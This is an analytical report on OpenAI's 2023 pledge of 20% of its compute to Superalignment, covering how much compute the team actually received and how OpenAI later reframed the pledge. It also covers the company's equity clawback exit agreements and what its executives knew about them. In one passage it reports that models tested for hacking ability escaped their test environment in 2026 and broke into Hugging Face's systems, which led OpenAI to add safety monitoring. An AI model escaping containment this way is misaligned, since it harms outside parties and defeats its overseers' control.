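OpenAI did not publish compute figures with its pledge, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. Its pledge would then amount to 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If its total capacity were 100 units in the first year and doubled every year, 5 units a year would be 5% of capacity in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

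In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, to be used over four years. If it had 100 units then and its compute doubled every year, the pledge would come to 20 units in total. Someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 20 units in the first year and 160 in the fourth, or 300 over the four years, which is fifteen times as much.

A third reading falls between these two. OpenAI may have been counting chips or the hours of work that chips do. The researchers could use a fifth of the chips in each of the four years, but they could use a fifth of the hours only once. If OpenAI meant a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, the researchers should have had 20 units every year.

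| Year | Total capacity | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 20 (10%) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 (1.25%) | 20 (5%) | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 | 20 (1.3%) | 80 (5.3%) | 300 |

OpenAI could also have provided most of the compute in the final year. If it provided 1 unit in each of the first three years, it would have to provide 17 in the fourth, only about 2% of that year's capacity. OpenAI could have delayed in good faith, since Leike and Sutskever planned to build the automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards. But a delay would also suit OpenAI financially, because 20 units become a smaller share of its capacity every year.

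In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed the company's commitments to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. OpenAI made these deals more than two years after the pledge, so under the announcement's wording, none of that compute increases the amount it promised to Superalignment.

### What the team received

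The main investigation of the pledge is Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024. Kahn cited about six unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

According to the sources, OpenAI gave each team a regular compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on graphics processors for new projects. The Superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised share, and executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but the sources said Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor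 Murati responded to Kahn.

The refusals would be good evidence that OpenAI's leaders gave the Superalignment team a low priority if product teams usually got the compute they asked for. But OpenAI may have been short of chips and rejected most flex requests, in which case the team was in the same position as everyone else. OpenAI's records of flex requests between July 2023 and May 2024 would show which explanation is right.

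The sources did not know exactly what OpenAI had promised the team. One said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

This uncertainty weakens the claim in Fortune's headline that OpenAI "never delivered". The team existed for a little over ten months, so on an even schedule it was due only 4 or 5 of the 20 percentage points before OpenAI dissolved it. Even if it had received that amount, it would have been far below 20%. The sources' statement therefore counts against OpenAI only if the pledge meant 20% from the start, or if the team received much less than 4%, and Kahn doesn't report how much it received.

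Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, reports that the team received only around 1% to 2% of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. It does not specify what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of the July 2023 base, the team got less than half of the 5% a year that an even schedule required. If it is a share of OpenAI's total capacity, and that capacity had already doubled from 100 units to 200, then 2% would be 4 units a year, close to the 5 on an even schedule. The age of the hardware also matters, because older chips generally do less work in an hour. Tech Brew's figure is second-hand, so it is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's own budgets would be.

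Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, adding that the research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

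Leike is an especially good witness because he helped write the pledge, led the team that expected to benefit from it, and was describing recent events. But he wrote that the team "sometimes" struggled for compute, and in the posts that Kahn quotes he did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. His account confirms a shortage but does not indicate how large it was.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five supported Leike's account and said the problems got worse after the board fired Altman and he returned. Another said the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if a small budget shrank further, but they suggest different causes.

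If the trouble began after the firing, the most likely explanation is that the team lost Sutskever's influence. The sources said he was the only member with enough standing at OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's compute. Some reports said he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after late November. If the trouble began in July 2023, the firing can't explain it, because the team was already short of compute while Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was in charge. The team's quarterly budgets, starting with the third quarter of 2023, would settle when the trouble began.

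The sources took a risk by talking to Kahn. They told him they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time restricted criticism by former employees. But they may have had grievances, and those who worked together may have been repeating the same estimate of the team's share.

The team did have enough compute for some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

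The team very likely never received 20% of the July 2023 compute. About six people said so, Leike's posts fit their account, and OpenAI's later defence concerned who was meant to receive the compute, not how much the team got. The evidence that the team fell behind an even schedule is weaker because it depends mostly on the second-hand figure of 1% to 2%.

### The end of the team

Kahn reports that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other positions in the company. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm. Holmes saw a possible advantage in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

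If OpenAI had promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke that promise no later than May 2024, when it disbanded the team, even though it had three years left to provide the compute. If it had promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, researchers elsewhere in the company could still use it if enough of them stayed.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. He said that by August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, so staff lists would be better evidence than his estimate. Even an accurate count would not show how much compute the remaining researchers used.

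Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism in a joint post, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. If he was right, OpenAI's leaders were already moving away from the kind of research they had promised the compute for. Kahn does not report that they disputed the shortage.

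### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their first question was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They cited the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article.

Their wording gave OpenAI some leeway in how it answered. They left out "secured to date", which made the pledge sound larger, but they also replaced superintelligence alignment with the much broader subject of AI safety. If OpenAI planned to honour the commitment, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking. They asked what percentage of its compute it was actually devoting to safety only if it did not plan to honour the commitment.

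OpenAI replied in a letter around the start of August that its commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and "not just to a specific team". It said it continued to uphold the commitment, but did not say how much compute it had used so far or give a schedule for the rest. Altman made the same argument in a post on 1 August, which Engadget reproduces and which he introduced with "as we said last july".

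| Statement | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | None given for the spending | "this effort" |
| Main text of the announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | "the next four years" | "superintelligence alignment" |
| OpenAI's letter to the senators, 2024 | Resources "we had secured" | "a multi-year period" | "AI safety" |
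| Altman's post, August 2024 | "the computing resources" | None given | "safety efforts across the entire company" |

OpenAI has a reasonable case that it never promised all the compute to one team. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected many teams to contribute, and they dedicated the compute to the problem rather than the team. But they introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, and most readers would have assumed that the team would receive much of it. OpenAI is not known to have corrected that assumption until more than a year after the announcement, by which time it had dissolved the team. It could have done so in May, when Kahn asked for comment.

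OpenAI's claim about what it "always intended" could be tested against its records from 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Leike presumably discussed the figure before they published it, and someone must have worked out what it would cost. A message from June or July 2023 showing that the 20% was to be divided among several teams would strongly support OpenAI, while one showing that it was all meant for Leike and Sutskever would contradict the letter.

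The change in purpose is harder to defend. In the announcement, Leike and Sutskever described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. They listed misuse, disinformation, bias and addiction among other risks OpenAI was already addressing. Work on those risks could be called AI safety, but it isn't superintelligence alignment. If OpenAI was already using 5 units a year for such work in July 2023, it could have met the broader version of the pledge without doing anything new.

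Altman's "as we said last july" is only partly accurate. He and OpenAI were arguably restating who could receive the compute, but they broadened what it was for. They also added "at least", which made the 20% a minimum, though this makes little difference if much more spending can count towards it.

### Whether OpenAI can still meet the pledge by July 2027

The four-year period of the pledge ends on 5 July 2027. If any safety work counts and the 20% is measured against the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the company could easily meet the pledge and may already have done so.

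OpenAI's use of compute for monitoring in 2026 is a good example. In August, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. But in the illustrative example, OpenAI has 800 units of capacity in the fourth year. If a tenth of that went to monitored work, monitoring would use another 16 units, or four-fifths of OpenAI's entire pledge.

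It is debatable whether monitoring counts as work on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had changed its approach to safety after models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. Controlling capable AI systems is close to the concern that Leike and Sutskever described, and they expected teams to contribute "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". But monitoring is also partly routine work in building and testing new models, which OpenAI might have to do even if it did no research on superintelligence.

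OpenAI also paused some of its training of new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The smaller training jobs and evaluations it ran to test its safeguards might count towards the pledge, but compute it left idle could not reasonably count.

If only research on superintelligence alignment counts, OpenAI would still have enough compute to keep its promise. Even if it had used no compute for such research in the first three years, 20 units would be only 2.5% of its capacity in the fourth. But there is no public evidence that it has used that much or plans to. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least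 safety-adjacent projects". The representative may not have known the term, and OpenAI's researchers could be doing such work under another name.

Under the most demanding reading, OpenAI promised 20% of all its compute every year. OpenAI's letter to the senators tied the pledge to compute it "had secured", so the company does not accept this reading, and the 2023 announcement supports the company on that point. Nothing in the sources' accounts of the team's first year suggests that OpenAI ever used that much compute for superintelligence alignment.

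The trial of Musk's lawsuit gave lawyers a chance to ask about the pledge under oath. Sutskever, who had co-led the team, testified, as did Murati, who had helped decide on its requests for compute, according to Kahn's sources. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), but his claims did not depend on the pledge, which OpenAI made five years after he left. The full transcripts would show whether Sutskever or Murati discussed the team's compute.

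To check the pledge, an outside auditor would need OpenAI's inventory of the compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, its rules for what counts as safety work, and its allocations to each project since then. The inventory matters most, because without it nobody can work out how much compute 20% was.

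## What OpenAI's leaders knew about the equity clawback terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a release, which included a promise never to disparage the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman replied that he had not known, and Vox then published an agreement with his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity.

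The documents leave little doubt about the terms. But a signature on a document does not prove that the signer had read it, understood it or knew how colleagues were using it.

### How the terms worked

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units, a form of equity that gave them a share of the company's future profits. According to Business Insider, pay at OpenAI included a base salary of $300,000 and about $500,000 a year in these units, so employees who lost them could lose most of what they had earned.

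The employees held their units through a holding company called Aestas. Its rules appear in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023. A quarter of each grant normally vested after one year, and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years.

If an employee received 1,000 units and resigned exactly two years later, 500 would have vested and she would lose the rest, as is normal at a startup. But she would then have 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If she didn't, the agreement would reduce her vested units to zero as well, effective the day she left, and she might have to repay money she had received on them.

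A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events. The clause in the Aestas agreement concerns only such claims and does not mention criticism or secrecy. But it requires a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which allowed OpenAI to ask for much more.

OpenAI (2024) prepared a General Release for people leaving the company. Its first numbered paragraph let them keep their vested units in return for signing. By signing, they gave up their legal claims and agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate families.

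Even after a departing employee signed, OpenAI could take back her units and claim damages if it proved that she had broken the agreement. She could still give information to government agencies, but she gave up any money an agency might win on her behalf. The form became void if she did not sign it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60.

The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI cancel the vested units of a member it had removed on certain grounds. One ground was a good-faith decision that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company. Vox described this power as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed, which is broader than the text, though the ground is loose enough to cover many cases. OpenAI could also buy back the vested units of anyone who left, at fair market value, whenever it wanted.

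Finally, OpenAI decided who could take part in tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company sell their equity to investors. Members also could not transfer their units without OpenAI's consent, so it could leave someone holding units worth millions of dollars on paper with no way to sell them.

### How OpenAI treated people who left

OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tried to list everyone who might have signed one. In a comment on the post, a person who worked there in 2017 said he had no equity to lose because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit. OpenAI could not threaten anyone's equity until it created its for-profit company in 2019.

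Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left around spring 2023, evidently understood the threat. He said he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", Fortune reported. Another former employee, who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also signed the release, but commented on the 2024 post that she was "pretty sure it never occurred to me" that OpenAI could take back her equity. Her comment suggests that the executives could have missed the threat too, since she missed it in a document that affected her own money.

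Vox published the best evidence of deliberate pressure. In the spring of 2024, a departing employee asked for another week to review the exit papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another departing employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

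One departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Whoever wrote the new papers had noticed the original threat and chosen to replace it with another. Vox could not establish who had authorised the change. OpenAI's internal emails about his refusal should show whether staff consulted a senior executive.

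Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reports that he had to surrender what would probably have been a huge sum of money. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts can be true if Kokotajlo gave up the money because he believed OpenAI would carry out its threat, and OpenAI never did.

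Still, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the Aestas agreement. The agreement required OpenAI to cancel the units of anyone who did not sign within 60 days, stating that they "shall be cancelled". If anyone missed the deadline, OpenAI must have ignored its own rule or allowed an exception. Its register of units would show whether such a person's holding ever fell to zero. No former employee is known to have produced evidence that it did.

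### The events of May 2024

Piper published her first report on Friday 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement and described its lifelong ban on criticism, its secrecy clause and its threat to vested equity. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources considered this a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

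The reply was evasive. OpenAI may never have cancelled any units, but it had told departing employees that they could lose theirs, so a promise not to cancel units changed the situation for anyone deciding whether to sign.

Altman responded the next day in a post on X, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that OpenAI's earlier exit documents had included "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been in any document or communication. He took responsibility, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and said the company was already changing the language.

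Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to employees leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." By his account, OpenAI's staff noticed the problem around mid or late April, several weeks before Piper's report.

On 22 May, Vox published its second report, with copies of the documents. The same day, Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the exit contract at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A recording of the meeting could be valuable, because an employee may well have asked Altman when he first heard about the threat.

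OpenAI told Vox that evening that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". It said it would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

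According to comments on the 2024 post about the agreements, OpenAI told some people that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement promise, and others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The former employee at METR was unsure what legal effect OpenAI's email to her had, because the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Another person got OpenAI's permission before mentioning his release in public, because he thought he still had to keep the original promise secret.

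The terms on selling equity took longer to change. CNBC (2024) reported in June 2024 that control over sales had become a major topic among current and former employees, and that OpenAI had circulated a document about its tender offers to calm them. That month the company told employees that current and former staff could take part in tender offers equally. According to Fortune (2024), earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to sell and had penalised those who joined competitors. Yet in May a spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". This could be accurate if OpenAI had limited the amount they could sell rather than the price, but it was misleading about how the company had treated them.

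### Who signed the documents

| Document | Date | Signers | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement | 10 April 2023 | Altman | Loss of vested units unless a leaver signs a release of claims within 60 days |
| Separation letter | 2024 | Yoon and Kwon | A notice that leavers must sign the release to keep their vested units |
| General Release | 2024 | Lightcap | Vested units in return for a release of claims, secrecy and non-disparagement |

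No one signed all three documents, so no signature alone proves that the signer knew how the whole scheme worked. The agreement Altman signed contained the threat to equity but not the promise of silence. Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed a letter that mentioned the threat and a "release of claims" but not the promise of silence. Only the General Release contained both, and Vox reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed it.

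### Kwon and Yoon

The short separation letter covers final pay, company laptops and health insurance, and says that departing employees with vested units are "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. Yoon signed it as the sender, and Kwon signed below her for OpenAI GP, the company that managed Aestas.

Kwon's position is difficult because he was a lawyer signing a brief letter about a legal requirement. The published copy has the day and month blacked out. If he signed it before the "catch" in April 2024, he signed a plainly worded threat and apparently saw no problem with it. If he signed it afterwards, OpenAI was still sending the threat when his team knew it was wrong.

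He may not have looked at each letter. This one lists him as general counsel, although OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy later questioned whether he still held that post in November 2023. If he had given it up by then, staff may have been adding his signature to an old template. That would make the signature weaker evidence that he had read this letter, but someone presumably approved the template.

Kwon's message to employees can also be read in two ways. By "this" he may have meant that the team had only just discovered the cancellation clause, or that it had only just realised how the clause, the release and the promise of silence worked together. The second reading is more plausible, because the legal department's standard letter repeated the clause. Even on that reading, "catch" understates the company's responsibility for the effect of its own forms.

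The evidence shows that Kwon signed a letter containing the threat. By his own account, his team knew of the problem by about April 2024. The evidence also very strongly suggests that he knew before then that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units, but it does not show that he approved the seven-day emails or the threat about tender offers. The messages in which his team first described the problem would show what the team had found and whether it told anyone to stop sending the old papers.

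Yoon ran the department that normally handles departures, so she was well placed to know about the practice. Her signature makes it very likely that she knew what OpenAI was telling departing employees about their units. But Vox attributes the pressure emails only to OpenAI representatives, and it is not known whether Yoon wrote, approved or saw them. She had left the company by the time Vox published its second report.

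### Lightcap

The General Release is the most revealing of the documents, because anyone who read its first page would learn that OpenAI was offering departing employees equity they had already earned. The confidentiality and non-disparagement promises come later but are easy to find, since each has its own numbered paragraph and the clause on recovering equity refers to both.

Lightcap probably signed many of these releases, because each one took effect only after both OpenAI and the departing employee had signed it. This makes it harder to believe that he never learned what was in the form, unless an assistant or an automated system added his signature.

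If Vox is right that Lightcap signed the document, it is better evidence of knowledge than the one Altman signed, because it is shorter and contains the whole bargain. It does not prove that Lightcap knew staff were refusing people more time. He is not known to have explained publicly what he understood at the time, and his account would add more to the documents than any other executive's.

### The case for Altman's denial

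Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement, once for its manager, OpenAI GP, and twice on behalf of its members. Piper later recalled finding that all three signatures were his. They are on the same page and have the same date, which suggests he signed them in one sitting rather than reviewing the terms on three occasions.

The clause about releases is on page 51. Chief executives often sign long agreements after a lawyer has told them what matters, and this one was a revision of an earlier one. Kwon said the provision dated from 2019, so the lawyers may have copied it into the 2023 version without pointing it out. Altman also had less personal reason to study the rules than his colleagues, because he held no OpenAI equity.

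A careful reading would have told him that departing employees could lose vested units if they refused to release their claims, but not that OpenAI had added a lifelong promise not to criticize the company to the release, or that its staff were giving people a week to sign it.

In his denial, Altman first mentioned a provision and then wrote that he did not know "this was happening", a phrase more natural for a practice than for a clause. If he meant that he did not know staff were threatening departing employees, his signature from 2023 hardly contradicts him. Vox read the denial more broadly and paraphrased him as saying that he "didn't know we had provisions that threatened equity".

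OpenAI apparently never took anyone's units, which also supports Altman's account. A cancellation might have led to a lawsuit or a complaint from a well-known researcher, and either could have reached the chief executive. A threat that nearly everyone gave in to would have caused less trouble, and former employees who had signed were not allowed to tell their former colleagues about the terms.

### The case against it

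The broader reading of Altman's post is still reasonable. He was discussing the provision itself in the sentence before his denial, and most readers would have understood him to mean that he had not known about it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without his knowledge, and Kwon apologized but did not answer the question. OpenAI also did not reply when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents. Companies have many reasons to avoid such questions, so the lack of answers is only weak evidence against him.

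A better argument is that the agreement covered the equity that made up most of OpenAI employees' pay, and the power to cancel vested equity was not a routine detail. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual". A competent lawyer summarising the agreement for Altman might well have mentioned such a term. Anyone reading the agreement would also have had several chances to notice OpenAI's control over vested units, because the powers to cancel them, buy them back and block their sale all appear within a few pages of one another.

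The practice also lasted about five years. The 2024 post about the agreements estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, but that estimate was based on an incomplete list of former staff, without knowledge of who had signed. The secrecy clause would have stopped departing employees from discussing the terms with their friends at OpenAI, but the staff who prepared the papers were free to tell Altman.

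It is harder to establish what Altman knew in the weeks before Piper's report. Kwon said the team had found the problem about a month earlier, and Altman wrote on 18 May that the company was already changing the documents. If someone told him in April, he knew for weeks and did not publicly correct the terms until a journalist exposed them. If he learned of the work only after Piper's report, his staff had been changing terms that threatened employees' equity without telling him. Either way, he may not have known before the team found the problem, but only the second possibility fits the impression his post gave that he had just found out.

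Mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which OpenAI also promised not to disparage the departing employee, may be another source of evidence. OpenAI excluded people with these agreements from its offer to release former staff from their non-disparagement obligations. The agreements differed from the standard form, so somebody at OpenAI probably had to approve them. If Altman negotiated one with a departing executive, he would have had good reason to know what ordinary employees were signing. The drafts and approval emails would show whether he negotiated any.

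The published evidence shows that Altman was in a position to know about the cancellation clause, but he may not have known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest he "did know", but his signature alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. His claim about vested equity was still wrong as a description of the contract he had signed, which allowed vested units to be cancelled, even if he meant it sincerely as a promise. He conceded in the same post that he should have known what was happening, so the only remaining dispute is whether he did.

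The lawyers' covering email from April 2023 would be the most useful evidence, especially if it summarised the changes for Altman. He appears to have signed electronically, and signing services usually record when a person opens and signs a document. A gap of 30 seconds would support his denial more strongly than a gap of two hours would undermine it, because he could have left the document open while doing something else.

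### Later evidence

In July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's employment practices. Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that year about the company's agreements with its staff. Both the letter and the complaint came after Vox's reports, and neither is evidence of which executives knew about the clawback terms. An investigation by the commission could reveal more, because the commission can demand internal emails.

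Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct accusation in an April 2025 declaration, which lawyers filed with a brief by 12 former employees in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

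Markov's declaration is good evidence that the episode destroyed his trust in Altman, but it adds little to what Vox had published. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that he reached his conclusion after Altman denied knowing about the agreements and documents with Altman's signature then came to light. Markov was therefore drawing an inference from the same signature as everyone else. He is not reported to have described a conversation or message in which Altman discussed the terms.

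Markov had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she was deciding at that stage, so she made no finding on whether Markov was right.

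At the 2026 trial, Altman faced questions about his honesty in general. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so," Bloomberg reported. That answer does not show what he knew about the exit agreements. To test his denial, a lawyer would have had to ask who sent him the Aestas agreement, what they told him about it, and when he first learned that OpenAI was threatening people's equity. If anyone asked him this in his depositions, the full transcripts would contain his sworn answers.
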